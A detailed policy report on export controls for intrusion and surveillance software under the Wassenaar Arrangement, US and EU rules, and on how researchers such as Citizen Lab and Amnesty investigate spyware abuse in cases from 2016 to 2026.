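The damage was limited, though. Ruiu planned to hold the contest without HP and was looking for other backers. HP had sponsored a related contest in Vancouver that March, and Ruiu found Canada's version of the rules much clearer than Japan's, according to a report reproduced by MacSurfer. *Mobile Pwn2Own™ 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (Gorenc, 2017) describes the Zero Day Initiative's plans for a contest in Tokyo in November 2017, with more than $500,000 in prizes. Wassenaar members did not amend the text until that December, so the obstacle in 2015 seems to have been uncertainty about Japanese law more than an outright ban in the Wassenaar text.

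The other cases are less well documented. Goodwin and colleagues cite a news report about a British student who restricted part of a dissertation on ways around EMET, a Microsoft toolkit that makes Windows programs harder to exploit. Symantec testified that it was delaying a product in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do, and that other American companies, which it did not name, were withdrawing from international research.

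The most serious prediction was that flaws would remain unfixed while researchers waited for licences. VMware illustrated this with a real flaw and a hypothetical delay. Mulholland warned that small research firms would stop reporting flaws if each report needed a licence, and that some would sell them on the underground market instead. But he also said that more than half of the flaws reported to VMware in 2015 came from people or organisations in Wassenaar countries, most of which already had the controls. Under his interpretation of the controls, most of those reports would have needed a licence. The reports evidently kept coming, which suggests either that European authorities did not interpret the controls as he did or that researchers were unaware of them.

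Vann Van Diepen, a senior State Department official, cited Europe's experience to reassure Congress. He said that most other members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy". Ganzer put the number at 31 countries. HP's withdrawal four months earlier shows that this was too optimistic, at least for Japan, but Van Diepen was right that Europe had seen nothing like the American revolt.

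Opponents offered two explanations for the quiet abroad. Mulholland said that the other countries had no vibrant software industry to harm, and Microsoft's witness told the hearing that about 81% of the world's security companies were American. The Microsoft paper attributes the quiet to weak application. Some governments had exempted large parts of the industry, at times through private decisions for a handful of companies. Others had no clear enforcement system and did little or no licensing. If that is correct, Europe's experience shows that governments could tolerate the controls by applying them lightly, but it is not good evidence that the controls were harmless when enforced or that they restrained spyware vendors. Without published licensing data, outsiders could not tell how much of the quiet came from sensible guidance and how much from neglect.

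### The case for the controls

Human rights groups had campaigned for the controls but did not defend the American draft. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* reports an assurance that the controls were not meant to restrict research into exploits, or even their sale. Privacy International nevertheless found the draft lacked clear protection for such research, and urged academics, lawyers and the technology community to send comments. Human Rights Watch, Access and other groups filed a joint comment with EFF, which Lichtenbaum and colleagues list among the comments expressing serious concern. The campaigners wanted a narrower rule that still restrained spyware vendors, whereas many companies wanted to reopen the international text.

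Some security researchers shared the campaigners' aim. Bratus and colleagues, whose technical criticism was among the most detailed, accepted that government surveillance endangered activists' lives. They expected the danger to grow because computing technology usually becomes cheaper and more widespread. They proposed controlling exfiltration instead, to protect activists without hindering research.

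Officials also defended the principle of a control. Ganzer said that the members meant to cover purpose-built suites that let an operator enter a system and take its data without the owner's knowledge. She argued that a control shared by 41 states, and followed voluntarily by several others, would reach a good portion of the market. Van Diepen denied that dual use made such software impossible to control. The international lists for nuclear, chemical and missile technology already cover items with peaceful uses, including software, and governments have long experience of licensing them.

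Mulholland thought the comparison with physical weapons misleading. When he was serving in the British army, Russian officers arrived for an arms inspection with a list showing 36 missile launchers. His unit took them to the hangars, where they counted 36. He then showed the committee a 40-line printout of the code for Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, which he could copy, email or post online. This is a strong argument against controlling an exploit as if it were a missile, but a weaker one against controlling complete spyware systems, because vendors sell those with servers, installation and years of support, leaving contracts and payments that a government can trace.

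Critics also proposed punishing the people who misuse hacking tools. Microsoft's witness recommended prosecution under existing computer-crime laws, and Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, suggested sanctions. Prosecution would do little for the dissidents the campaigners wanted to protect, since a government that spies on its own dissidents is unlikely to prosecute its own police. Another state can impose sanctions, so they avoid this problem.

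### The Hacking Team leak

In July 2015, while BIS was still collecting comments, an intruder broke into the Italian spyware vendor Hacking Team, and its internal emails circulated worldwide. Wolf later named it among the companies whose products the controls were meant to cover. According to Cristin Flynn Goodwin, the Microsoft lawyer who testified and was lead author of *Rethinking Intrusion Software*, the emails showed that Hacking Team had sold its software to regimes such as those in Ethiopia and Sudan. She added that the Italian government had licensed the company under the new controls.

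The leak helped supporters of the controls because a vendor's own records confirmed what campaigners had pieced together from brochures and infected devices. It also helped opponents, because Italy had adopted the Wassenaar text and recognised the product as a listed item, yet still allowed the company to keep selling it. American researchers could reasonably ask why they should accept a heavy burden for a control that had not stopped one of its main targets.

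Goodwin spoke for a company that opposed the controls, and she did not date the sales. Some or all of them may have predated the European controls, which had been in force for only about six months when the emails came out. Even so, the Italian licence shows a weakness that better wording could not fix. The definition covered Hacking Team's product, but Italy alone decided whether to grant the licence, and it did.

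### Congress and the end of the draft

Officials had not expected the revolt. Before agreeing to the text in 2013, Commerce had shown the idea to an advisory committee of industry volunteers, who raised no objection. Cheri McGuire of Symantec told the hearing that, to her company's knowledge, no cybersecurity firm then sat on the committees. She also understood that the committees had seen different wording from what Wassenaar members adopted. Wolf said that American officials had believed the control would affect only a very small number of products, but later learned that others could reasonably read the same words as covering much more. The definition failed a test that any definition has to pass, because engineers and licensing officials did not apply it the same way.

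Congress took up the industry's case. In December 2015, about 125 members from both parties wrote to Susan Rice, the president's national security adviser, warning that the draft rule could damage national security. Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on 12 January 2016. McCaul called the Wassenaar language "simply unworkable". The government was also divided, and the Department of Homeland Security asked for the merits of the rule to be re-examined. Wolf promised that the next step would not be a final rule.

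The remaining disagreement was over whether to rewrite the American rule or the international text. Van Diepen preferred to look for a satisfactory American rule first. The entries were on the least sensitive part of the Wassenaar list, which gave each government considerable flexibility, and the United States was free to add exceptions. Rewriting the rule would have removed the problems that BIS itself had created, such as the presumption of denial and the lack of an exception for sharing within a company.

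Symantec, Microsoft, VMware and a trade association of 64 technology companies wanted the United States to renegotiate the control at Wassenaar. Mulholland said an American exception would not be enough, because it would free VMware to send information out of the United States but leave a researcher in Poland subject to Polish rules when he reported a flaw to VMware. The companies were right about this if European governments enforced the text as broadly as VMware read it.

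The companies prevailed on 1 March 2016, when Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry associations that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls on intrusion software. Lichtenbaum and colleagues report that she also committed the government to seeking the complete deletion of the controls from the Wassenaar list. Deletion required the consent of all 41 members, and Van Diepen had already told Congress that he expected the others to begin by asking why America was having problems when they had applied the control for more than a year without trouble.

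## 2016 to 2022: the repairs, and what the controls then did

In 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to revise the controls. According to SecurityWeek, the December plenary turned down the American requests and agreed only on minor changes of wording. More than half of the 41 members belonged to the European Union, where the controls had been in force for two years. Jim Langevin, a congressman who followed the issue closely, particularly regretted that the plenary had not fixed the control on technology for developing intrusion software.

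The American delegation had brought in technical experts from the security industry. One was Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and specialises in vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting flaws to the people who can fix them. She called the 2016 result a disappointment but said the delegation had already expected to need another year. According to Hinck, governments had until March to propose changes for that year's negotiations, so a failed attempt delayed changes by a full year. Bipartisan groups of lawmakers urged the new Trump administration to try again. It did, and in December 2017 the members adopted exemptions for much of the work that researchers had said the controls would block.

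### What the members changed

Wassenaar members changed "operate" and "communicate with" to "command and control" in the openings of 4.A.5 and 4.D.4. Hinck and BIS both group this change with those of December 2017, but the Arrangement's own summaries list amendments to both openings at the 2016 plenary and no further change to them in 2017. The new verbs were therefore probably among the minor changes that had disappointed the Americans.

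The changes still mattered, because the old wording could cover defensive work. An analyst who runs a malware sample in a test environment is operating it in the ordinary sense, and a scanner that looks for infected machines may communicate with the malware on them, but neither directs it. "Command and control" is the security industry's term for directing infected machines remotely, so it describes a spyware vendor's control screen much better than "operate" did. Penetration testers gained less, because they also direct the code they plant. Members kept the word "generation", so a tool that automatically writes exploits still matches 4.D.4.

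The 2017 note to 4.D.4 exempts software designed only to provide updates or upgrades. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the rule that later brought the note into American law, sets out two conditions. The update must operate only with the authorisation of the owner or administrator of the receiving system, and the updated software must not become intrusion software or a 4.D.4 tool. The note therefore exempts automatic updaters. It probably also exempts the tools engineers use to repair hospital servers while they are running, since the engineers have the hospital's permission and leave behind an ordinary server program. Critics had complained that the 2013 definition ignored permission, and the note made it relevant for updates and upgrades.

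Lichtenbaum and colleagues thought the note would also protect general programming environments and antivirus tools that update themselves. That reading seems generous, because the note covers only software "limited to" updating, and an antivirus product does much more.

The most important changes concern 4.E.1, the technology entry. New notes state that its controls on know-how for intrusion software, and for the tools that make and run it, do not apply to two activities:

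- Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people or organisations responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.
- Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with the people or organisations responsible for dealing with it.

These notes address the objection that researchers would need licences to report flaws. The Polish researcher in VMware's example could now privately explain his exploit to the company's response team without first asking the Polish government. Grooten (2017), who worked in the industry, welcomed the result in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*. He had worried less about people who sell attack tools than about disclosure and joint efforts to dismantle botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

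### Objections that remained

The members did not change the definition of intrusion software. Hinck pointed out in January 2018 that it might still cover legitimate security products unrelated to disclosure or incident response.

The exemptions also depend on who receives the information. If two researchers in different countries discuss a new way around a phone's defences, and neither is responsible for fixing the phone, the exchange falls outside both definitions. Much security research happens this way before anyone has a particular flaw to report.

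A third gap is that the notes exempt technology but not software, so a researcher who sends the program that generated an exploit still has to check 4.D.4. The UK government's *UK Export Control List* (2025) defines cyber incident response as exchanging necessary information "or software", which is closer to what responders do. The 2021 American definition mentions only information.

### The American licence exception

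The United States took almost four more years to adopt the revised text. In October 2018, BIS updated US law to match the rest of the 2017 list but left out both surveillance entries. It published an interim rule for them on 21 October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The final rule followed on 26 May 2022. BIS received 12 comments on the interim rule, compared with more than 260 on the 2015 draft.

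The main reason for the calm was a new licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. Unlike the 2015 draft, it lets exporters send the listed items to most of the world without applying for a licence. Whether an exporter can use it depends on the destination, recipient and intended use.

American export rules sort countries into groups. The table shows how ACE applies to the main groups. It is based on the final rule on govinfo and examples from BIS and Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022).

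| Recipient's country | Government recipient | Private recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Outside groups D and E | No licence | No licence |
| In D:2, D:3 or D:4 only, such as Israel and Taiwan | Licence, with narrow exceptions | No licence |
| In D:1 or D:5 (national security concerns or arms embargoes), such as China and Vietnam | Licence | Licence, with exceptions |
| In E:1 or E:2 (embargoed or sanctioned) | Licence | Licence |

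Private recipients in the third row can still receive intrusion tools without a licence if they are subsidiaries of American companies, banks, insurers or civilian medical institutions. Other private recipients can receive them without a licence for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The rule also exempts most deemed exports to private individuals from these countries, which removes much of the burden that companies with international research teams had feared. The exceptions for governments are narrower. For example, the national incident response teams of Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan can receive the tools to respond to an attack.

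Regardless of these other terms, an exporter cannot use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator. Read literally, this rules out the exception for any sale of spyware for covert use, even to the police of a close ally, because police who secretly infect a suspect's phone do not have the owner's permission. Penetration testers have that permission, so the American rule distinguishes their work from covert spying by the intended use of the software rather than its code.

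Penetration-testing products that use encryption stay under older encryption entries, which have their own licence exception. A vendor might therefore have escaped the new condition by adding encryption to an intrusion tool, so BIS's final rule also applies that condition to penetration tools under the encryption exception.

### One flaw, four transfers

Suppose a researcher at an American firm finds a flaw in a router made by a private company in Vietnam. She wants to send the company four things so that its engineers can fix the flaw. The answers below follow the final rule and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022).

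1. **A description of the flaw.** She needs no licence, because the rule does not control information about the discovery of a vulnerability.
2. **An exploit that proves the flaw is serious.** The exploit is probably intrusion software, but intrusion software itself is still not on the list, so she can send it.
3. **A private explanation of how she built the exploit.** This is technology for developing intrusion software. The maker is responsible for the repair and will use the explanation for that purpose, so the vulnerability disclosure note removes it from control.
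4. **An unpublished program, without encryption, that delivers the exploit to test routers and controls it there.** This falls under 4D004, the American version of 4.D.4, and the disclosure note does not help because it covers only technology. She therefore turns to ACE. Vietnam is not in group E, and the maker is private. Vietnam is in a group where private recipients normally need a licence, but ACE makes an exception for vulnerability disclosure. She has no reason to suspect misuse, so she can send the program too.

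Small changes in the facts would alter the last answer. If the recipient were a Vietnamese telephone company and the state held a quarter of its voting shares, BIS would treat it as a government end user, and she would need a licence for the program. She could still send the explanation, because the disclosure note applies to any recipient. She would also need a licence if the router maker wanted to keep the program to improve its security in general, or if she demonstrated the program at a training session that Vietnamese officials attended. If an email showed that the maker meant to try the program on a competitor's routers, she could not use ACE, even if the maker were in Germany.

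Under the 2015 draft, she would have needed a licence for the program from the start, and officials might have refused it. The new rule is much better for her, but it requires her to find out who owns the recipient and who will be in the room. One company told BIS that such checks would discourage work with foreign bug hunters, since exporters would have to ask about government ties before talking to them. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because people working for a restricted government could otherwise obtain the tools on its behalf.

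BIS expected the whole rule to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year, far fewer than Google had predicted for itself under the 2015 draft. This estimate is rough. BIS based 120 of the applications on actual shipments under existing entries, but it had no trade data for the new intrusion software entries, so it derived the other 50 from general statistics on exports of telecommunications, computer and information services. It estimated that the extra paperwork would cost all exporters a combined $2,520 a year, counting only the half-hour needed to complete each form. A commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied a better figure.

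### The EU's catch-all for human rights

The American repairs mainly helped people whom the controls had caught by accident. The EU was also concerned with sales that the controls missed. Its new dual-use regulation, in force since September 2021, defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Unlike the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software, this one specifies the product's purpose rather than how it gets past a device's defences.

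Article 5 of the regulation adds a catch-all control for such items when they are not on the EU's list. It applies if an item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law. A national authority can tell an exporter that it needs a licence. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must inform the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. None of the EU's older catch-alls covered a sale of unlisted surveillance software to an abusive police force. American law has no close equivalent to Article 5, according to Akin Gump's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*, which describes the US controls as limited to listed items.

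SIPRI gives several examples of unlisted products that Article 5 might cover, including services that trick mobile networks into revealing a phone's location and data-retention systems, which store intercepted material for the police to search later. Vulnerability scanners, which organisations can use on their own networks, could also be covered because intruders can use them on other people's.

In October 2024, SIPRI found that authorities and exporters had made only limited use of the control, and suggested that exporters did not understand how to apply it. The EU issued guidelines that month (Council of the European Union, *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5*, 2024). As SIPRI explains them, an item is "specially designed" if it was developed mainly for covert surveillance, even if it has other uses. Surveillance is covert if the person under surveillance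 could not objectively expect it. Under the guidelines, an exporter's duty to check also covers components, such as equipment that inspects the contents of network traffic.

These explanations leave difficult cases unresolved. Under the guidelines, facial recognition could be a cyber-surveillance item when it analyses stored video. But much of that video comes from cameras in plain view, and SIPRI doubts that software using it was designed for covert surveillance. The final text has no worked examples, although businesses asked for them when the Commission published a draft in 2023.

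The wording on knowledge is a more serious weakness. Under the guidelines, an exporter is "aware" of a prohibited use only if it has positive knowledge of it, whereas the American test also covers an exporter that has reason to know. The guidelines tell exporters to assess each sale, but a vendor that asks its customers few questions will gain little positive knowledge, and officials would have to show that it knew more than it admitted.

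The regulation required the Commission to evaluate the catch-all after 10 September 2024. SIPRI hoped the evaluation would lead to case studies written with member states and campaign groups. SIPRI also proposed changing the human rights guidance that exporters are told to consult, because governments wrote it for arms sales and it does not explain how to judge a country's record with surveillance technology.

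### What the licensing figures show

In the controls' first years, outsiders had almost no licensing figures. The 2021 regulation required member states to share more information, and in January 2024 the European Commission published guidelines on how to collect it. The European Commission (2025) later announced the first report to include extensive licensing data.

In 2024, EU member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items, according to the European Commission. They issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials, so they refused about 4% of the applications they decided. The number of licences was fairly stable, at 330 in 2023, while denials seemed to be falling.

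Only 18 of the applications were for intrusion software. The Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that 233 were for equipment to intercept telecommunications and 46 were for communications monitoring software. Intrusion software, the subject of the 2014 and 2015 dispute, therefore made up roughly one in 18 of the EU's surveillance applications a decade later.

The number may be small because exporters sell few intrusion tools from the EU, or because they cover many deliveries with one licence. Some may also fail to apply when they should, or sell from elsewhere, as some spyware vendors did when they moved business across borders. The figure is evidence against the fear that ordinary security research would swamp the licensing offices, but it doesn't show whether researchers stayed within the exemptions or didn't know the rules applied to them.

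The low refusal rate is just as hard to interpret. Authorities may approve nearly everything, or exporters may drop doubtful sales before applying, in which case the control works without producing a denial. It is also unclear how many of the 13 denials concerned intrusion software. The apparent fall in denials may have nothing to do with surveillance, because denials for all dual-use goods also fell, from 831 in 2022 to 487 in 2024, according to the European Commission (2026) and its earlier report.

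Penalties for breaking export-control rules rose from 122 in 2023 to 144 in 2024, but that total covers everything from machine tools to chemicals, so it is not evidence that anyone enforced the surveillance entries in particular. More fundamentally, a licence records only a government's decision about a proposed sale, not whose phone the customer later infected. A licensing authority would count an approved sale to an abusive police force the same way as a sale to a careful one.

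### Consensus after 2022

After Russia, a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, many other members imposed sanctions on it. The arrangement still published its *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) that December, and Global Affairs Canada, the Canadian foreign ministry, has since incorporated a December 2023 edition into its own controls. But adding contentious controls became harder. Switzerland proposed a control on the phone-location services described above, but SIPRI thought it unlikely to pass soon because of political divisions among the members. Members also received a proposal to control data-retention systems.

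Germany and Spain put data-retention systems on their national lists instead. The EU's 2025 update did the same on a larger scale for quantum computers and advanced chips, and the Commission has recommended ways for member states to coordinate their national lists. This avoids a veto and lets governments that agree move quickly, but the rules begin to differ between countries. A German company needs a licence to export a data-retention system, while a competitor in an EU country that hasn't listed these systems needs one only if the catch-all applies.

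States can use the same freedom to loosen controls. Israel tried in early 2016 to define intrusion software more rigorously, but Hinck reports that within months it had substantially reduced its licence requirements instead.

Consensus was already hard to reach before the invasion, as the failed talks of 2016 show. Since 2022, any further repair has required agreement between Russia and governments that are mostly in open conflict with it. Allied states can add a missing item to their own lists without Russia. Fixing a bad definition that way would be harder, because a researcher who reports a flaw across three countries needs the exemption in every country from which the information is sent.

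## 2012 to 2026: how outside investigators found what the controls did not

Neither the Wassenaar Arrangement nor the Pall Mall Process has inspectors to check how governments use the spyware they buy. Most public knowledge of misuse comes from Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, Amnesty International's Security Lab, journalists, and the technology companies whose products spyware attacks. In *Paragon's Spyware*, Citizen Lab's director, Deibert, names ten vendors whose products the lab was the first to link to abuse. The reports on Gamma Group and Hacking Team date from 2012, before Wassenaar members agreed to control intrusion software. The other eight appeared between 2016 and 2025, when the controls were already in force in most member states.

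### How investigators trace spyware

Investigators often start with the control servers that infected phones report to. Deibert told The Record, a cyber-security news site, that researchers can often recognise these servers by their fingerprint, the way they respond to a connection. Researchers send the same request to addresses across the internet and list the computers that respond as the vendor's servers do. The results sometimes also point to the government running the system.

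A scan finds servers, but investigators usually need to examine phones to find victims. A phone keeps logs of programs that ran, crashed or were still open when it switched off, and spyware often fails to delete every entry. Suppose the messaging app in the earlier picture-preview example crashes at 10:02, an unfamiliar program starts at 10:03, and that program then contacts a server with a known vendor's fingerprint. Each event could have an innocent explanation, but the three together are hard to explain without spyware.

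Cimpanu (2025) reports in *iOS 26 change deletes clues of old spyware infections* that the iOS 26 update makes iPhones overwrite one important log at every restart. Earlier versions added new entries to the end of the file, so investigators could find signs of an old infection. An owner who installs the update and restarts the phone may now destroy that evidence.

Apple and WhatsApp can see attacks on their own systems that university laboratories cannot, and both warn the people affected. Citizen Lab treats Apple's warnings as high-confidence indicators that someone has targeted the recipient with spyware. Investigators can use a warning to identify whose phone to examine, although it does not show whether the attack succeeded or who ordered it. According to Google's *Buying Spying*, the company tracks about 40 spyware vendors and attributes to such firms half of the known zero-day exploits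 used against its products and Android devices.

Leaked documents can reveal how spyware is sold, which examining phones cannot. Citizen Lab's *Hooking Candiru* (2021) describes a price proposal in which the Israeli vendor Candiru listed Iran as a restricted country, although Microsoft had seen victims there. In December 2025, Amnesty and three news organisations published findings from leaked internal papers, sales material and training videos of Intellexa, which makes the spyware Predator. Intellexa had also marketed Predator as Helios, Nova, Green Arrow and Red Arrow, according to The Hacker News' *Intellexa Leaks Reveal Zero-Days and Ads-Based Vector for Predator Spyware Delivery* (2025). A licensing officer who searched old applications for "Predator" could therefore miss those that used another name.

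Investigators cannot always identify an attacker from the exploit used. Google found the same iPhone exploit in Intellexa's attacks on targets in Egypt and in an operation by Russian government-backed hackers against Mongolian websites. Intellexa and the hackers may both have obtained it from a third party.

Checks by a second laboratory reduce the risk of error. In 2026, the SHARE Foundation, a digital-rights group in Belgrade, reported that someone had targeted at least 14 people connected with Serbia's student protests and opposition. Citizen Lab and Amnesty each confirmed the forensic analysis, according to The Cyber Express' *Pegasus, New NoviSpy Variant Found on Serbian Students and Opposition Figures* (2026). Such checks are good at catching a mishandled phone or misread logs, but less good at catching a mistaken indicator that all the laboratories use.

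### A text message to Ahmed Mansoor, 2016

On 10 and 11 August 2016, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons if he opened a link. Attackers had already targeted him with spyware from FinFisher and Hacking Team, so he forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab.

Citizen Lab researchers opened the link on their own iPhone and recorded what happened. Working with Lookout, a mobile security company, they found that the web page used three zero-days in succession to install spyware. The link led to a network of servers that Citizen Lab had already connected, partly by scanning, to the Israeli vendor NSO Group. The spyware was Pegasus, NSO's main product.

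This was unusually good evidence because the researchers had a working copy of the attack, not just traces of an old one. It was weaker evidence of who had sent the messages. Citizen Lab pointed to the Emirati government based on the choice of target and his history, but had no contract or licence to show that the government was NSO's customer.

Apple fixed the flaws about ten days after learning of them, which protected iPhone owners who installed the update. The Emirati authorities still arrested Mansoor in March 2017, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

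### The WhatsApp attack, 2019

In May 2019, WhatsApp fixed a flaw that let an attacker infect a phone by placing a video call, even if nobody answered. The company said attackers had used NSO's technology to target about 1,400 devices in April and May. It later sued NSO.

Citizen Lab volunteered to help work out who the targets were. Bill Marczak, a senior researcher there, took part, according to ETV Bharat's *Israeli Firm Used Zero-Click Spyware To Hack Phones Using Targeted Ads* (2026). The group identified more than 100 journalists and human rights defenders in at least 20 countries.

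The case is valuable because WhatsApp could observe the attack across its whole network, whereas a laboratory can examine only the phones people bring to it. At least 7% of the targets belonged to groups that spyware vendors say their customers should not target. NSO disputed the allegations and said it licensed its technology to governments only to fight terrorism and serious crime. Neither side showed what the other 1,300 or so people had done. They may have included criminals, as well as dissidents whom Citizen Lab did not recognise.

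### The Pegasus Project, 2021

The Pegasus Project began with a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Amnesty and Forbidden Stories, a journalism non-profit in Paris, obtained the list and shared it with reporters from 17 news organisations, who identified the owners of some of the numbers. Amnesty's Security Lab then examined 67 phones belonging to people on the list.

Of the 67 phones, the laboratory found signs of a successful infection on 23 and of an attempted infection on 14. Results for the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. Traces appeared on 34 of the 52 iPhones but on only three of the 15 Android phones, which do not keep the logs that Amnesty's method relied on.

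Amnesty could examine only the phones of people whom reporters had identified and who agreed to hand them over, so these proportions cannot be applied to the whole list to conclude that Pegasus had attacked more than 25,000 phones. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Hidden Spyware Use in War May Be More Widespread Than We Realize*, also distinguishes listed numbers from confirmed attacks, describing the more than 1,000 Azerbaijani numbers that the project revealed as "potential" targets. A separate investigation in 2023 produced a much smaller but firmer count, finding that Pegasus had targeted at least twelve Armenian public figures and officials.

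NSO denied that the numbers were a list of its customers' targets and suggested that they might have come from an ordinary service for looking up phone numbers. Amnesty's best reply was that on some phones, the first traces of Pegasus appeared soon after someone had entered the number on the list, in a few cases within seconds. That timing is hard to explain if the list had nothing to do with Pegasus, although it does not show that customers went on to attack every number.

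Amnesty gave copies of data from four iPhones to Citizen Lab, which confirmed the infections and reviewed the method. Amnesty then published its indicators and software so that anyone could repeat the tests. Publication makes the findings much easier to trust, but vendors also learn from it which traces to remove from the next version.

### Paragon in Italy, 2025

Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel in 2019, presented itself as the responsible alternative to NSO. It claimed it would never sell to authoritarian or non-democratic regimes, according to Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025). Italy, a democracy and a Wassenaar member, was therefore the sort of buyer Paragon said it wanted.

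Citizen Lab mapped servers it linked to Graphite, Paragon's spyware, and shared the results with Meta, WhatsApp's owner. In January 2025, WhatsApp warned roughly 90 people that attackers had targeted them with Graphite. The Italians among them included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who run a group that rescues migrants at sea.

Citizen Lab examined their Android phones and found a distinctive trace on Casarini's and Caccia's that it associated with Paragon. WhatsApp confirmed that it made the same association. The researchers did not find the trace on Cancellato's phone, but they cautioned that Android logs are patchy and phones overwrite them. Paragon's chairman replied that some of the information Citizen Lab had given him appeared to be inaccurate, but he did not say what was wrong with it.

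In June 2025, the Italian parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services reported that the services had used Graphite on Casarini and Caccia with legal authorisation. It found no evidence that they had used it on Cancellato. Days later, Citizen Lab reported that it had found Graphite on the iPhones of two journalists, one of whom was a colleague of Cancellato's at Fanpage. Both had agreed to an examination after Apple warned them on 29 April.

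Outside investigation thus led a government to admit using the spyware, which is rare. But a forensic trace on a phone does not show whether a court or minister approved the surveillance. Cancellato's case remained open. Paragon said that it had offered Italy a way to check whether anyone had used its system against him, and that it ended its Italian contracts when the authorities declined. Italian officials disputed that account. The vendor's records might have answered the question, but investigators could not make either side open them.

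### Spyware delivered through advertising, 2026

On 15 October 2026, Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection* publicly confirmed for the first time that an online advertisement had delivered spyware without the victim clicking on anything. Confiant, an advertising-security company in New York, published a parallel investigation the same day. Both concern Discover-Tech, an Israeli company that presented itself as an ordinary advertising business.

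Automated auctions usually sell advertising space in apps and on websites in less than a second. Bidders receive details about the device that will display the advertisement, such as its internet address and advertising ID. iTnews' *Australian gov, media networks reached by Israeli firm's spy ads* reports that Discover-Tech used this system to place advertisements carrying a small program that reported each device to the company's servers. Nothing further happened to most devices, but if a customer had selected a device on a control panel called Controlium, the servers sent back code that could lead to an infection.

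Citizen Lab analysed records of 3.77 billion advertising bids from March to June 2026. Discover-Tech won about 442 million of the auctions, across 75,373 apps and 120,768 websites. *Handys lassen sich ohne Klick per Werbeanzeige hacken*, from the German news site Netzpolitik, describes the records as Discover-Tech's internal logs. The logs show no purchases or app installations resulting from the advertisements. That is suspicious for an advertiser, but Citizen Lab noted that the system might not have recorded them reliably, according to IBTimes UK's *Researchers Suspect Ad Firm Linked To Spyware Used Ad Auctions* (2026).

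The bidding records show how far the advertisements reached, but the evidence of hacking comes mainly from Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. TechRadar's *Just when we thought targeted ads couldn't get any worse* reports that some of its journalists noticed their devices behaving strangely in 2024 and contacted Citizen Lab. Al Jazeera then shared its network logs. According to Clubic's *Derrière cette société certifiée par Google se cachait une machine à logiciels*, the logs show a device contacting Discover-Tech's servers, then a server that assessed the device, and finally a command server. The researchers also recovered a file from a Windows computer and concluded with high confidence that it was a recent version of Candiru's spyware.

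News reports count 45 or at least 45 affected devices at Al Jazeera, but they differ on what happened to them. Daily Sabah's *Israeli firm used online ads to run vast spy operation* says they were Windows devices that were compromised, while Clubic says they were targeted. Either way, the confirmed cases fall far short of the claim in ITPro's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware* that the advertisements installed spyware on phones around the world.

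Careless security at Discover-Tech helped the researchers identify its customers. Controlium's login pages exposed part of their source code, which the researchers used to rebuild the control panel without logging in. They also downloaded login records that anyone could reach without a password. Some belonged to at least two Candiru employees and others to staff of Bindecy, another spyware company, according to Cadena 3's *Gobiernos utilizan anuncios online para hackear dispositivos con spyware de 'cero clic'*. These records are better evidence of a business relationship than investigators usually get, but they do not identify the governments behind the attacks.

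Confiant's findings supported the link with Candiru and suggested that infections were a small part of the operation. The company estimated that Discover-Tech placed at least 10 million advertisements a day and that a tiny fraction of them were tied to Candiru. Daily Sabah reported that the investigators saw connections to Candiru's servers from nine countries, with Belgium accounting for 56% of the activity, though a device's location does not show which government was spying on it.

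The advertisements also appeared on networks at the Pentagon, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Australia's nuclear science agency. Citizen Lab cautioned that an advertisement's appearance on a network does not by itself show that anyone there was a target. The Australian agency said it had found no impact on its systems. Discover-Tech did not respond to journalists, and they could not reach Candiru's owners.

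### What this evidence can verify

An inspector checking compliance with an export control would want to know who sold a tool, whether the seller had a licence, what conditions the licence set and how the customer used the tool. Outside investigators mostly answer the last question. They can show that Pegasus was on a Serbian student's phone, but the phone holds no record of what a licensing officer in Israel knew about the buyer. Without the licence, nobody can tell whether the seller broke the rules or the rules allowed a sale that led to abuse. Company structures also make the sale harder to trace. SMEX (2025), a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, found at least five layers of holding companies between NSO and its ultimate owners.

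The known victims are not a random sample of the people governments attack with spyware. Journalists and activists are more likely than drug traffickers to send their phones to Citizen Lab, so the published cases cannot show what share of spyware use is abusive. Vendors can reply that the laboratories never see the criminals their customers catch. The laboratories can show that a particular attack was an abuse without knowing how common abuse is, but a government would want to know that when deciding whether to ban a product or license it more carefully.

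A country may also have few known cases because nobody has looked. Panagiotopoulos points out that investigators in a war may have no chance to examine a phone before the evidence is lost, and that most reports of wartime spyware cannot be independently verified. When the *Times* of London reported that the CIA had used Pegasus to send false messages to Iranian commanders, John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab objected that the claim had no clear source or official confirmation.

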